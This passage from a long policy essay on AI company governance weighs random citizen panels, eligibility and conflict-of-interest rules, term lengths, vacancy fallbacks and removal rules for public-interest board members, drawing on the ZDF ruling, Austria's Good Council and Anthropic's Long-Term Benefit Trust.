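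The government's equality assessment, *Health Bill* (2026), offers some evidence against the governors. It cites research suggesting that their influence varied considerably between trusts. It also reports that they tend to be older and perhaps better off than the people they represent, but notes that nobody publishes overall figures.

The proposed replacement is large-scale political appointment. In a committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Helen Morgan pointed out that one minister would appoint 143 chairs and roughly 1,000 non-executive directors. She warned of "political capture" and wanted impartial civil servants to make the appointments. The health minister, Karin Smyth, replied that it would be wrong to exclude ministers because they answer to Parliament for the NHS. The Conservative Gregory Stafford agreed that governors often lacked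 influence but wanted to give them more power.

Smyth's argument is reasonable for a taxpayer-funded health service but much weaker for a private company. Still, an AI company's founder could easily argue, in a similar way, that an 8 percent turnout shows nobody cares about the election, and propose a more "flexible" arrangement. Few people would defend a vote with such low turnout.

### Choosing people at random

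Selection by lot avoids most of these problems. Nobody can campaign for a place, so a company or government gains nothing by signing up supporters. Organisers usually invite a large random sample of households. They then draw a panel from those who accept, so that its mix of ages, sexes, regions and education levels resembles the population's.

The designer still has to decide which population to draw from. But checking that 25 people are real is easy, especially if they have to turn up in person.

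A random panel can be unrepresentative by chance, and this is more likely when the panel is small. Suppose 30 percent of a large population belongs to one faction, such as people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. The chance that exactly three members of a five-person panel belong to it is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.2 percent, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three people out of five. Adding the chances of four (2.8 percent) and five (0.2 percent) gives the faction about a 16 percent chance of a majority. The table shows the chance of a majority on panels of other sizes, and for a faction of 45 percent.

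| Panel | Votes for a majority | Faction of 30% | Faction of 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 16% | 41% |
| 11 | 6 | 8% | 37% |
| 25 | 13 | 1.7% | 31% |
| 50 | 26 | 0.1% | 20% |

A panel of 25 is therefore quite safe from a faction of 30 percent. A larger panel helps much less against a faction close to half the population, but that is probably acceptable, since such a faction would often win an election too.

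These figures hold only if everyone is equally willing to serve. If members of the 30 percent faction are twice as likely as others to accept an invitation, they make up 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.7), or 46 percent, of the volunteers. Their chance of a majority on a panel of 25 then rises from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. Balancing the panel by age and sex won't fix this unless the faction's members differ from other people in those respects. Organisers can also ask volunteers about their attitude to AI and balance the panel on that, although some volunteers may lie. Paying people properly also helps, because it attracts those who aren't enthusiastic enough to give up their weekends unpaid.

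### Seating citizens, or asking them to choose

A company could fill its public-interest seats directly by lot. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for members of the public on AI companies' boards, according to the Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies*. Random selection would be one way to find them, though he did not necessarily have that in mind.

Most boards have room for only a few public-interest members, and a group of three or five chosen by lot is often unrepresentative. These people would also take on a director's full legal duties and face executives who know far more than they do. Some would do well, but a company that wanted weak oversight might welcome this method.

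The more promising use is to have a larger random panel choose from a shortlist. At Calder, the nominating commission could find six qualified candidates for a seat. A panel of 25 would question them over two weekends, vote by secret ballot and disband. Adding names to the list would then give the public more choice, rather than giving the founder more power as it does when the founder picks. The commission would still keep out people who could not do the job.

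The panel's short life is an advantage because its members have no seats to keep and can't build alliances. If the organisers keep the members' names private until the vote, outsiders have little chance to lobby or bribe them.

### Austria's Good Council

In 2024 a random panel decided what to do with €25 million of private money. The money came from Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heir to a chemicals fortune. Her team invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents aged 16 or over. About 1,400 replied, and a research institute selected 50 who together resembled the population.

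The Good Council (in German, Guter Rat) met in Salzburg over six weekends, heard from experts, and worked with professional facilitators. Members received €1,200 per weekend, plus travel costs and help with childcare. Engelhorn had no veto. In June the council divided the money among 77 organisations. The largest share, €1.6 million, went to a nature conservation group.

The council shows that a private owner can hand over a real decision and accept the result, and that 50 strangers can agree on something complicated. Payments to members would have come to about €360,000 if all 50 had attended every weekend, a negligible cost for a large AI company.

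But distributing money is easier than choosing who will control a company. Engelhorn wanted to give the money away, and no powerful interest stood to gain much by influencing the council. An AI company's founders and investors would have much more reason to interfere in the choice of board members.

### A random council for AI constitutions

In June 2026 the law scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a different use for selection by lot in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026). Under his plan, 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three constitutions, the documents companies use to train AI models how to behave. They would serve for two years after a three-month briefing, and would choose from drafts by AI companies, research groups and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model on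 one of the three.

Like Calder's panel, the council would choose among finished options instead of writing its own. It would be large enough that a faction of 30 percent would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a majority.

The plan's main weakness is the government's role. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would probably help compile the briefing. It would also assess the drafts and could call the council back to consider amendments. Officials would not choose the council's members, but they would strongly influence what the members knew. The plan also relies on federal contracts for enforcement, so an administration that disliked the council's choices could presumably drop the requirement. A company that used a random panel to fill board seats could write the panel into its charter and leave the government out.

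### Expertise, secrecy and the organisers

A panel that chooses from a shortlist has to judge which of several qualified people seems honest, independent and willing to say no. Juries make similar judgments about witnesses, including expert ones. Most people know little about AI or company law, and a few weekends won't change that much, but the panel doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe to release.

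Panels with harder tasks rely heavily on their advisers. Since 2018 Michigan's constitution has given the job of drawing electoral districts, once done by politicians, to thirteen voters picked at random from a pool of applicants. In December 2023 a federal court threw out thirteen of their districts in the Detroit area, finding that the commissioners had drawn them mainly on the basis of race. The commissioners, though independent of the politicians, had largely followed their own experts' advice on what the law required.

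Secrecy is a bigger problem for citizens who sit on the board than for citizens on a panel that only chooses its members. Directors may see unreleased research, security weaknesses and financial results that could move the share price. Ordinary people can keep secrets, as American grand juries do, and a citizen director who leaked them would face the same legal consequences as any other director. But if some of the material were classified, a director would need a security clearance, and a government agency could keep someone out of important discussions by refusing one. A selection panel would need only the candidates' records and perhaps a public account of the company's recent decisions.

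The hardest objection to answer is that the organisers can influence the result. Whoever runs a panel decides which experts speak, what goes into the briefing and how the facilitators frame the question. Some of the Good Council's money went to groups that campaign for taxing wealth, the cause for which Engelhorn is best known. The members may well have chosen these groups without any influence from her, but an outsider can't easily tell, because her team set up the process and hired the people who ran it.

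Calder could have its nominating commission hire the facilitators and publish all the briefing material. Each candidate could name one expert to speak to the panel, which would give the losing candidates fewer grounds to complain that the briefing was biased. Calder's managers should have no contact with panel members outside the recorded sessions. Since the commission also draws up the shortlist, the panel should be able to reject all six names and ask for new ones.

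The draw also needs protection against rigging. If the organisers could secretly repeat it until they liked the result, they would need about six attempts on average to give a 30 percent faction a majority on a panel of five, and about 57 on a panel of 25. A computer can run either number of draws in well under a second. Calder should therefore publish a numbered, anonymous list of volunteers in advance. It should then pick from the list using a formula and numbers it can't control, such as the results of a national lottery on a date it has already announced.

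## Deciding who may serve

Calder AI now has a commission to find candidates and a randomly selected panel to choose among them, and no official takes part. But a ban on political appointment only limits who selects a member. The panel could still give the public-interest seat to a serving senator, or to a consultant who earns half her income from Calder. The charter therefore needs separate rules on who may serve.

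### The German ruling on ZDF

The most fully reasoned rules on members' ties to government come from a dispute over ZDF, a German public broadcaster. In 2009 the conservative majority on a ZDF supervisory body decided not to extend the contract of the broadcaster's editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, according to Observacom, a group that studies media policy. The Local's *Court* (2014) names Roland Koch, then premier of Hesse, as the leader of the opposition to Brender. The states of Hamburg and Rhineland-Palatinate asked Germany's Constitutional Court to review the treaty that governs ZDF.

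ZDF's 77-member Television Council set programme guidelines and elected the director general, while a 14-member Administrative Council supervised the business. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* (2014), the Federal Constitutional Court counted 34 members of the Television Council as part of the state or close to it. The states had sent 16 of them, political parties 12, the federal government three and local authorities three. They held 44 percent of the seats, and members with similar ties held six of the 14 seats on the Administrative Council. Each group could block any decision that needed three-fifths of all members, such as dismissing the director general.

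State premiers chose another 16 members of the Television Council, who were supposed to represent broad areas of society. Counting them, 50 of the 77 members had links to the state or were chosen by the premiers.

The court limited state-linked members to a third of each body, so that there are at least two independent members for every state-linked one. It thought denying them a majority or a veto would not be enough, because members had been meeting beforehand in two party-aligned groups known as "circles of friends". The law can do little to regulate informal meetings, but the court could at least reduce the number of politicians in them. It applied the same limit to committees, which settle many questions before the full body votes. Otherwise politicians could have used ZDF's committees the way Union Pacific's directors used their executive committee.

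The court treated people as state-linked if they had political decision-making power or competed for an office that carries it. Ministers, legislators, political appointees, mayors and party delegates meet this test. Judges and people sent by universities do not, although many of them hold public posts.

The remaining two-thirds of the seats needed protection too, because premiers who chose those members freely could pick allies. The court held that officials may reject a social group's nominee only in exceptional cases and for a specific legal reason. It also required lawmakers to bar ministers, legislators and leading party figures from the independent seats, even if a trade union or a church nominates them, though ordinary party members may serve.

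Independent members come from particular groups, but the court described them as "advocates of the interest of the general public", so they closely resemble public-interest members. The court also worried that a fixed list of nominating groups would favour large associations and go out of date. Calder's charter names six institutions to form its commission, so it should provide for a review of that list, perhaps every ten years.

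One judge, Andreas Paulus, thought the limit far too generous and wanted to exclude members of the executive, or at most give them a sixth of the seats on the Television Council. He wrote that all but one of the council's members belonged to one of the two circles, and that anyone who stayed outside gave up all influence. The majority replied, in effect, that the state organises public broadcasting and that officials' views are part of society's diversity. Those are fair reasons for letting some officials supervise a public broadcaster, but they hardly apply to Calder. Paulus's position suits it better because a private AI company can hear officials' views without giving them votes.

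### One third of nine seats

The German rule allows up to three state-linked members on a body of nine. The table shows whether those three could block a decision if the share of votes needed is calculated from all nine seats.

| Voting rule | Votes needed | Can three block when all seats are full? | Can three block when one independent seat is empty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | No | No |
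| Three-fifths or two-thirds | 6 | No | Yes |
| Three-quarters | 7 | Yes | Yes |

The limit works only while the independent seats are filled. A government that could delay a single appointment could veto the most important decisions without adding anyone to the body.

The rounding also matters on small bodies. A committee of three or five can have one state-linked member, and so could Anthropic's five-seat trust. ZDF's council could have 20, since it shrank from 77 members to 60 in January 2016, according to Observacom's *Public Media in Germany*.

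A company that wants no political appointments would allow no serving officials. Former officials would be eligible, but the company could still apply the one-third limit to them because they may share an outlook.

### Bars on office and cooling-off periods

ZDF's current treaty, the *ZDF-StV*, is a useful model for drafting. Its independent seats are closed to members of German and European legislatures and governments, full-time elected local officials, and members of a party's national or state executive. The treaty also excludes senior officials whom a minister can retire at any time. Their nearest American equivalents are officials whom the president can remove at will, a group that *Trump v. Slaughter* made much larger.

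Anyone on this list must wait 18 months after leaving the post before taking an independent seat. The same cooling-off period applies to ZDF's own employees and to people who work for other broadcasters or for media regulators. Treating both groups alike is sensible, since industry can capture a supervisory body as easily as politicians can.

The list leaves out candidates who don't yet hold office, although the court's test covers them. Calder should add candidates and senior campaign staff. It should also exclude ordinary government employees. ICANN would admit those whose work had nothing to do with policy, but an engineer at the Pentagon who might have no political power would still report to a boss there.

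An eighteen-month wait between leaving a political job and joining the board is rather short for an American company. A White House aide could leave after a president's first year and join the board while the same president was still in office. A five-year wait would outlast any single term, although a president who won a second term could still be in office.

A cooling-off period is also useful after service, because members who hope for a job may try to please whoever could offer it. Cuéllar, for example, left Anthropic's trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, but outsiders cannot check, and future trustees now know that such jobs exist.

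It would be hard to stop members from taking jobs elsewhere. California voids most agreements that keep people from working for a competitor, and few people would want to stop a safety expert from joining a government institute. But Calder's charter can forbid the company to hire or pay former public-interest members for two years. This rule would bind the company, so no court would have to enforce anything against the member.

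### Shares, grants and family

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares were trading publicly by 20 November. Public trading made indirect holdings harder to avoid, because almost anyone with a pension may soon own a little of the company through an index fund.

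Small indirect holdings are probably harmless. If Anthropic made up 3 percent of a fund, a trustee with $500,000 in that fund would have $15,000 in Anthropic, and a 10 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost her $1,500. A fund that invests only in AI companies is a bigger concern, as are shares in a rival, which would give her a reason to slow Anthropic down. A rule could allow broad funds, exclude everything else, and treat a spouse's holdings as the member's own.

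Grants can also create conflicts of interest, and these are easier to miss. Zachary Robinson, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism while he was a trustee. The centre has long relied on Coefficient Giving for most of its money, and therefore on Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. A decision that badly hurt Anthropic could have made his employer's main donor poorer, though Robinson may never have considered this.

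Family ties can connect the same organisations. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving under its earlier name, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. A rule covering only trustees' own relatives would miss this connection. Calder could ask candidates to list their employer's five largest donors and any family ties between those donors and the company's executives.

Calder's charter could set these limits.

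| Tie | Before taking the seat | While serving | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political office, candidacy or senior party post | Five-year gap | None | No limit |
| Job or consulting work for the company | Five-year gap | None | Two-year gap |
| Work for a rival, large supplier or large investor | Two-year gap | None | No limit |
| Shares in the company or a rival | Sale of all shares | Broad funds only | No gifts of stock for two years |
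| Grants from a large shareholder to the member's employer | Disclosure | At most 5 percent of the employer's budget | No limit |

A general rule is still necessary for ties that nobody foresaw. The ZDF treaty forbids any economic or other interest that could endanger a member's work. This wording is vague, so the company's management should not interpret it. An arbitrator could do so.

### How much to pay

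Anthropic pays its trustees but gives them no equity or share of profits. This is better than the usual arrangement for outside directors of large American companies, who typically receive more than $300,000 a year, over half of it in stock.

Unpaid members will mostly be rich or retired, or have employers who let them do the work in office hours, and they may not do much of it. If Calder instead expects 40 days a year and pays $2,500 a day, each member gets $100,000. That is a third of the total income of a professor who earns $200,000, but two-thirds for a retired teacher with a $50,000 pension, so losing the seat would hurt the teacher financially.

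No fee avoids this, but the company's control over the fee is a bigger danger than the amount. Calder should write the amount into its charter, raise it with inflation and pay every member the same, with no bonuses. ZDF's treaty requires publication of members' allowances and meeting fees, and a similar rule at Calder would also expose a quiet increase before an awkward vote.

The bar on consulting work should also cover speaking fees, research contracts and donations to a member's university, because a company can use any of these to reward a friendly member.

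### Security clearance

An AI company that works with intelligence agencies or tests its models for knowledge of nuclear weapons may handle classified information. Members need a security clearance to see it, and the government decides who gets one.

Requiring public-interest members to hold a security clearance gives officials an indirect veto over who serves. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely overturn a refusal. Officials can also use clearances to pressure an employer. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also suspended clearances held by Krebs's colleagues at SentinelOne, a private cybersecurity company. Krebs resigned from the company a week later.

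If Calder required every public-interest member to have a clearance, a president could remove a member by revoking their clearance. The charter should therefore let members keep their seats and votes without one. American rules for classified contractors allow this for most directors, since a company can formally exclude uncleared directors from classified material. The chair of the board normally needs a clearance, so a public-interest member who chaired Calder's board would be more exposed to a revocation than the others.

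Members without security clearances would still vote without some of the relevant information. Cleared colleagues or staff could give them an unclassified summary of the risks, though the officials who control the classified information would influence what the summary included. A commission may also favor former officials because they already have clearances, which would let the government's past decisions limit the pool of candidates.

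### Testing the rules on real appointees

Nine people have served on Anthropic's trust, and the trust has placed four people on the company's board. These appointments show whom different eligibility rules would have allowed or excluded.

| Person | Seat | Career | Government work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Trustee, 2023 | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | White House technology adviser until 2022 |
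| Kanika Bahl | Trustee, 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a health charity | None known |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Trustee since 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | None known |
| Paul Christiano | Trustee, 2023 to April 2024 | AI alignment researcher | Adviser to a British AI task force from 2023 |
| Zachary Robinson | Trustee, 2023 to January 2026 | Head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | None known |
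| Richard Fontaine | Trustee since June 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | State Department and National Security Council, then four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trustee, January to August 2026 | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Three presidential administrations, then California Supreme Court until 2021 |
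| Ben Bernanke | Trustee since July 2026 | Economist | Chair of the Federal Reserve, 2006 to 2014 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee since October 2026 | Harvard astrophysicist | Current member of JASON, which advises the government on defence and technology |
| Jay Kreps | Director, May 2024 to May 2026 | Co-founder of Confluent, a software company | None known |
| Reed Hastings | Director since May 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix | Head of California's State Board of Education in the early 2000s |
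| Chris Liddell | Director since February 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | Deputy White House chief of staff until January 2021 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director since April 2026 | Head of Novartis, a drug company | None known |

How many of the thirteen would fail depends heavily on whether the rule covers advisers.

| Rule at the time of appointment | Officials and judges only | Advisers as well |
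|---|---|---|
| No current government role | 0 | 2 (Christiano, Stubbs) |
| Five-year cooling-off period | 2 (Matheny, Cuéllar) | 5 (also Christiano, Fontaine, Stubbs) |
| Lifetime bar | 6 (Matheny, Fontaine, Cuéllar, Bernanke, Hastings, Liddell) | 8 (also Christiano, Stubbs) |

A bar on serving officials would not have excluded anyone from Anthropic's board. The five-year rule would have admitted Liddell by a few weeks but excluded Cuéllar, who had left the court a little over four years earlier. That seems the wrong way round, because Liddell had worked closely with a president who was back in office, whereas Cuéllar had been a judge, and the German court doesn't count judges as state-linked. Calder could exempt judges and extend the cooling-off period for as long as the president a person served is in office.

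Unpaid or occasional government advisers are a harder case. Someone who reviews technical questions for the Pentagon a few weeks a year is not an official, and excluding all such advisers would rule out many of the best scientists. But they may have conflicts of interest. Kahn describes Stubbs as a current member of JASON, which advises the Pentagon, while Anthropic is in a legal fight with the Pentagon. It would be reasonable to let such advisers serve if they take no part in decisions about any agency they advise.

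### Paul Christiano's three roles

Christiano's career is a test case for nearly every rule. He led alignment research at OpenAI, left in 2021, and founded the Alignment Research Center. He was one of Anthropic's first trustees until April 2024, when he resigned to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The government later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he served as a senior adviser there. In September 2026 he joined the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*.

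His government work would disqualify him from OpenAI's boards under a five-year cooling-off period. A bar on people who recently oversaw a rival might also exclude him, since he left Anthropic's trust less than two and a half years earlier. He would narrowly clear a five-year bar on former employees, but OpenAI would still need to ask whether he had kept any of its stock.

Yet he is an obvious choice for the job. Axios reports that he will join the foundation's safety and security committee, where he'll have to judge whether technical safety claims are true. Few people can do that, and most of them have worked for an AI company, taken money from its investors, or advised a government that tests its models. A charter that excluded everyone with such ties would leave the committee dependent on the company's staff to explain those claims.

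One solution is to let the selector waive a cooling-off period for a particular person, but only with a published reason and a large majority. Nobody should be able to waive the bars on holding office or owning shares, since a candidate can comply by resigning or selling.

### Former officials and missing safety specialists

Former officials bring knowledge that an AI company badly needs, such as how an agency decides to cut off a supplier and which threats it can carry out. Fontaine's experience would help with problems like Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A lifetime bar would also have excluded Bernanke, who left government twelve years before he joined the trust and can hardly owe much to the current administration.

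Former officials may remain loyal to old colleagues or to a party, and those who hope to return to government have to stay acceptable to the people who make appointments. The company may even want a former official for their connections. If Calder's trustees chose a president's former aide mainly to placate that president, the government would have influenced the appointment without asking for anything.

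Limiting the number of former officials works better than barring them for life. If they could hold no more than one-third of the seats, a five-seat trust could have only one. In July and early August 2026, three of the four members of Anthropic's trust were former officials: Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke. A nine-seat trust could have included all three and still had six members from other backgrounds.

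The trust's appointments have shifted toward people with government experience. Two of the first five trustees had held government office or advised a government, while all four who joined later had. Mowshowitz complains that the trust still doesn't look like an AI safety body, but this largely applies to the original five as well. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among them, though Matheny had also worked on catastrophic risks, and Bahl and Shah came from global health. In April 2024 the trust lost one person who could read a safety evaluation as an expert, and it had not found a replacement by late October 2026.

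The trust replies that the problem has changed. When it appointed Cuéllar, Anthropic reported Shah as saying that AI had become a factor in competition between countries and that "the Trust needs leaders who understand these dynamics". The company gave a similar reason for choosing Fontaine, saying his security experience would help with its decisions as its models became more powerful. Trustees also elect directors and advise on the company's effects on society, and neither task requires knowing how to train a model.

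This is a good case for having Fontaine or Bernanke on the trust, but it doesn't justify having no safety researcher. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise as areas of expertise for trustees. In October, the trust covered all of these except AI safety. None of the four directors it has elected to the board is a safety researcher either.

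Strict conflict rules may make gaps in technical expertise more likely. They exclude researchers with stock in an AI company and many who depend on grants from its investors, but they have little effect on retired officials. Calder could reserve one seat for someone who has done technical safety research. It could keep the ban on shares for that seat but allow the person's employer to exceed the 5 percent limit on grants if it published the amounts.

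## Setting terms, filling vacancies and removing members

Calder AI's charter now covers how to choose a public-interest member and who qualifies. A founder who dislikes the choice can still wait for the member's term to end or look for a reason to dismiss her. The founder may then benefit as much from keeping the seat empty as from filling it with a friend.

### Why renewal weakens independence

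A member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever decides on it. American state judges are a fairly good test of this, because they do similar work under different rules about keeping their jobs. Joanna Shepherd's 2009 paper *The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting* found that state supreme court judges tended to vote in line with the political preferences of the people who would decide whether they stayed. The pattern disappeared among judges in their last term before mandatory retirement.

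The United States openly used renewal as a threat at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose Appellate Body heard appeals in trade disputes. The body's seven members served four-year terms, renewable once, and any government could block a renewal. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean law professor, citing rulings he had helped decide. His colleagues then knew that their own rulings might lose them a second term.

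A single long term removes the pressure to please whoever decides on reappointment. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights had renewable six-year terms until 2010, when the member governments switched to single nine-year terms to make the judges more independent. Judges of Germany's Constitutional Court serve twelve years and can't be re-elected.

The drawback is that a poorly chosen member stays for years. A member who can't be renewed may also spend the last year looking for another job, although Calder's ban on hiring former members rules out one at the company. Technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, too. Someone who understood the leading systems of 2020 would have had to relearn most of the subject by 2026.

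### Anthropic's one-year terms

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which Zinner reports they can renew without limit. Anthropic gave no reason for the length when it announced the trust in 2023. Defenders usually argue that one-year terms are normal for boards and that members often stay much longer through re-election. Short terms also suit what the company called an experiment, because the trustees can soon replace a colleague who proves unsuitable. Busy people may also be more willing to serve for one year than for six.

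An Anthropic trustee depends for reappointment on two to four colleagues who know exactly how she voted. Most large American companies also elect their directors every year, but thousands of shareholders vote and few of them follow what each director does, so the comparison is a little misleading. According to Zinner, the trustees make appointments by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes the company's president. When the trust has only three members, two can presumably drop the third at the end of the year without explaining why.

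Outsiders would find it hard to tell if a trustee had left because her colleagues declined to renew her term. When Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson left in January 2026, Anthropic reported that they had "concluded their terms". Nothing suggests a dispute, but the same words could describe a refusal to renew.

### How quickly a hostile selector gains control

Suppose Calder sets up a trust of nine people who serve single six-year terms, with three terms ending every two years. The founder then wins over the nominating commission, which starts choosing people who will defer to management.

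The first three seats fall due within the next two years. The commission fills them, but three friendly trustees out of nine aren't enough for control. Two years later it fills three more and has six. Gaining control therefore takes between two and four years, depending on when the first round falls. If all nine trustees had one-year terms, the commission could replace them all within a year.

The table applies the same reasoning to other schedules.

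| Length of term | Seats falling due | Time until the new selector has chosen at least five of nine |
|---|---|---|
| One year | All nine every year | At most one year |
| Three years | Three every year | One to two years |
| Six years | All nine every six years | Anything from a few days to six years |
| Six years | Three every two years | Two to four years |
| Nine years | One every year | Four to five years |

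Long terms are risky if they all expire together, because a selector who gains power just before then can fill every seat at once. Staggering the terms gives Calder's other institutions at least two years to notice what the commission is doing and replace its members.

A body with staggered terms needs first terms of different lengths. Three of Calder's first trustees would serve two years, three four years and three six years. The trustees should draw lots for these terms, since a founder who assigned them could give the longest ones to friends.

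The calculation also assumes that people serve their full terms. Governors of the Federal Reserve have fourteen-year terms, and one term ends every two years, so a president who serves eight years should fill four seats. But Barack Obama appointed seven different people because so many governors left early. Anthropic's trust has had even faster turnover. Five of its nine members to date have left, three of them within about a year.

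If two of Calder's other trustees resigned before the first round, the hostile commission would have five seats after that round instead of three. Replacements should serve only the rest of the departed member's term, which at least keeps the later rounds on schedule. Careful recruitment probably matters more, and six-year seats should go only to candidates who can promise to serve the full term.

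### Empty seats at Anthropic

The dates on which trustees joined and left show how many were in office at any time.

| Period | Trustees in office, out of five |
|---|---|
| Start of the trust in 2023 | 5 |
| From Jason Matheny's departure in 2023 to April 2024 | 4 |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | 3 |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | 4 |
| January to July 2026 | 3 |
| July to August 2026 | 4 |
| August to October 2026 | 3 |
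| October 2026 to the November listing | 4 |

The trust has not had all five trustees since 2023. It had only three for about 22 months in total, and the longest such stretch lasted fourteen months.

The trust's seats on the company's board have also stood empty. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* notes that the trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but the company announced Jay Kreps's election only in May 2024. The post asks why it took so long. The trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026 and elected Vas Narasimhan to the fourth seat in April, which Anthropic said gave trust-appointed directors a majority. Kreps resigned in May, so the majority had lasted two months at most, after nearly three years of preparation. His seat then stayed empty for more than four months.

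There may be innocent reasons for all of this. Kreps ran a software company, and loops presumes that he left because of a conflict of interest. Suitable people without shares in AI companies are scarce, and Anthropic was growing so fast that the trustees may have had little time to search. But outsiders can't tell a careful search from a convenient delay, and both have the same effect on the board.

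### Three directors against three

Kreps's departure left three directors on each side. Under the charter in force before the November listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. He was one of the stockholders' three directors, so their side won whenever the two groups disagreed.

According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie only if he was a director himself and had no conflict of interest in the vote. The second condition would be of limited help to the trust's three directors if they wanted to dismiss Amodei. He presumably couldn't break a three-to-three tie because he would have a conflict, but he would keep his job anyway because a tied motion fails. With a fourth director, the trust's side could have won by four votes to three.

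Anthropic replaced this charter when it listed, so the tie-break may no longer apply. The trustees may also have filled the seat. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", a count that includes empty seats. Zinner adds that one of the four seats needs an additional approval, so someone could hold up that appointment.

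A company can make vacancies less harmful by changing how directors vote. Delaware lets a charter give some directors more votes than others, so Calder's charter could give its trustee-elected directors four votes in total even when only three are in office. Management would then gain nothing from an empty seat. The rule should stop applying if only one of them is left, because one person with four votes out of seven would control the company.

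The Delaware Code also lets the remaining directors elected by a particular class of shares fill vacancies among that class's directors, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. This is fast, but it lets the outsiders on the board choose their own new members, so Calder should treat it as a temporary measure until the trustees act.

### Deadlines, holdovers and reserves

A deadline for filling a vacancy achieves little unless missing it has a consequence. If Germany's parliament has not replaced a Constitutional Court judge within two months, the court must be asked to propose candidates. Since a 2024 reform, if the chamber responsible for the seat still fails to act, the other chamber can fill it.

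An outgoing judge stays on until a successor is appointed, an arrangement known as holdover. Josef Christ served about ten months beyond his term, until the parties agreed on candidates in September 2025. Directors of Delaware companies normally stay on in the same way.

Holdover doesn't help when a member dies or resigns, and it can make a member less independent. A trustee whose term has expired stays only until the selector chooses a successor, so the selector can delay the search if it likes her votes or replace her at any time if it doesn't. Calder should limit holdover to six months.

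A reserve list could fill seats left by resignations. When Calder's randomly chosen panel picks one of the commission's six candidates, it could also rank the others, and the runner-up could take over if the seat fell vacant within two years. This would take almost no extra work. The company should have to check the runner-up for new conflicts of interest first. The panel should keep the ranking sealed, because otherwise a founder who preferred the runner-up would have a reason to pressure the winner to resign.

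### A default appointing authority

All these arrangements can still fail if the people who should choose a member refuse to. Businesses and governments that use arbitration have the same problem, because a party that expects to lose can try to prevent the tribunal from forming.

The arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, provide fallbacks for when one side fails to appoint an arbitrator. In a case with three arbitrators, each side appoints one, and those two choose the third. If one side has not appointed anyone within 30 days of the other side's appointment, the other can ask an "appointing authority" to do it. If the two sides never agreed on an appointing authority, or the authority fails to act, either side can ask the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, to designate a person or institution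 to make the appointment.

When the authority chooses the third arbitrator, it normally sends both sides the same list of at least three names. Each side strikes out the people it objects to and ranks the rest, and the authority appoints someone from the remaining names. If it can't appoint anyone this way, it uses its own judgment. A side can't stop the appointment by refusing to take part, though it loses its influence over who is chosen.

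The WTO had no such fallback. From 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment to the Appellate Body. By December 2019 the body could no longer hear appeals because it had fewer than the three members required.

Calder could give its usual selectors 90 days to choose. After that, a default authority would choose from the commission's shortlist, or draw up its own list if the commission had not produced one. The Hague model gives this role to the Secretary-General, who answers to a council of diplomats from the member states. A strict ban on political appointment would therefore rule out that office, even though no single government controls it. Calder could use a private arbitration institution instead, and should get its agreement beforehand and name a substitute.

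The authority must also apply the same eligibility rules as everyone else. The founder would again have a reason to stall if they expected the authority to choose more agreeable people than the commission would.

### Who can remove a member, and for what

A six-year term does not protect a board member if someone can remove them at will. Commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission still have seven-year terms, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss them at any time.

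At-will removal makes sense for the directors whom trustees elect, because trustees can't give directors orders and the ability to replace them is most of their power over the board. Amendment No. 1 confirms that Anthropic's trust can generally remove the directors it elects. The trustees themselves need protection from at-will removal, because anyone who could dismiss them that way would indirectly control those directors too.

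Delaware law may also leave a way around the trust. Only the holders of a special share class can remove that class's directors without cause, but the Delaware Code does not give them the same exclusive right over removal for cause. The stockholders as a whole might therefore try to remove one of the trust's directors for misconduct, and Anthropic's founders hold just over half of the general vote. A charter should at least define misconduct narrowly.

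Delaware's rules on removing directors for cause come partly from a fight over Loew's, which owned the film studio MGM. In 1957 two factions each named six directors and agreed on a neutral thirteenth. After four resignations, the challengers had five directors and the company's president, Joseph Vogel, had four. The five met alone and tried to fill two vacancies, but the court threw out the appointments because a valid meeting needed seven directors.

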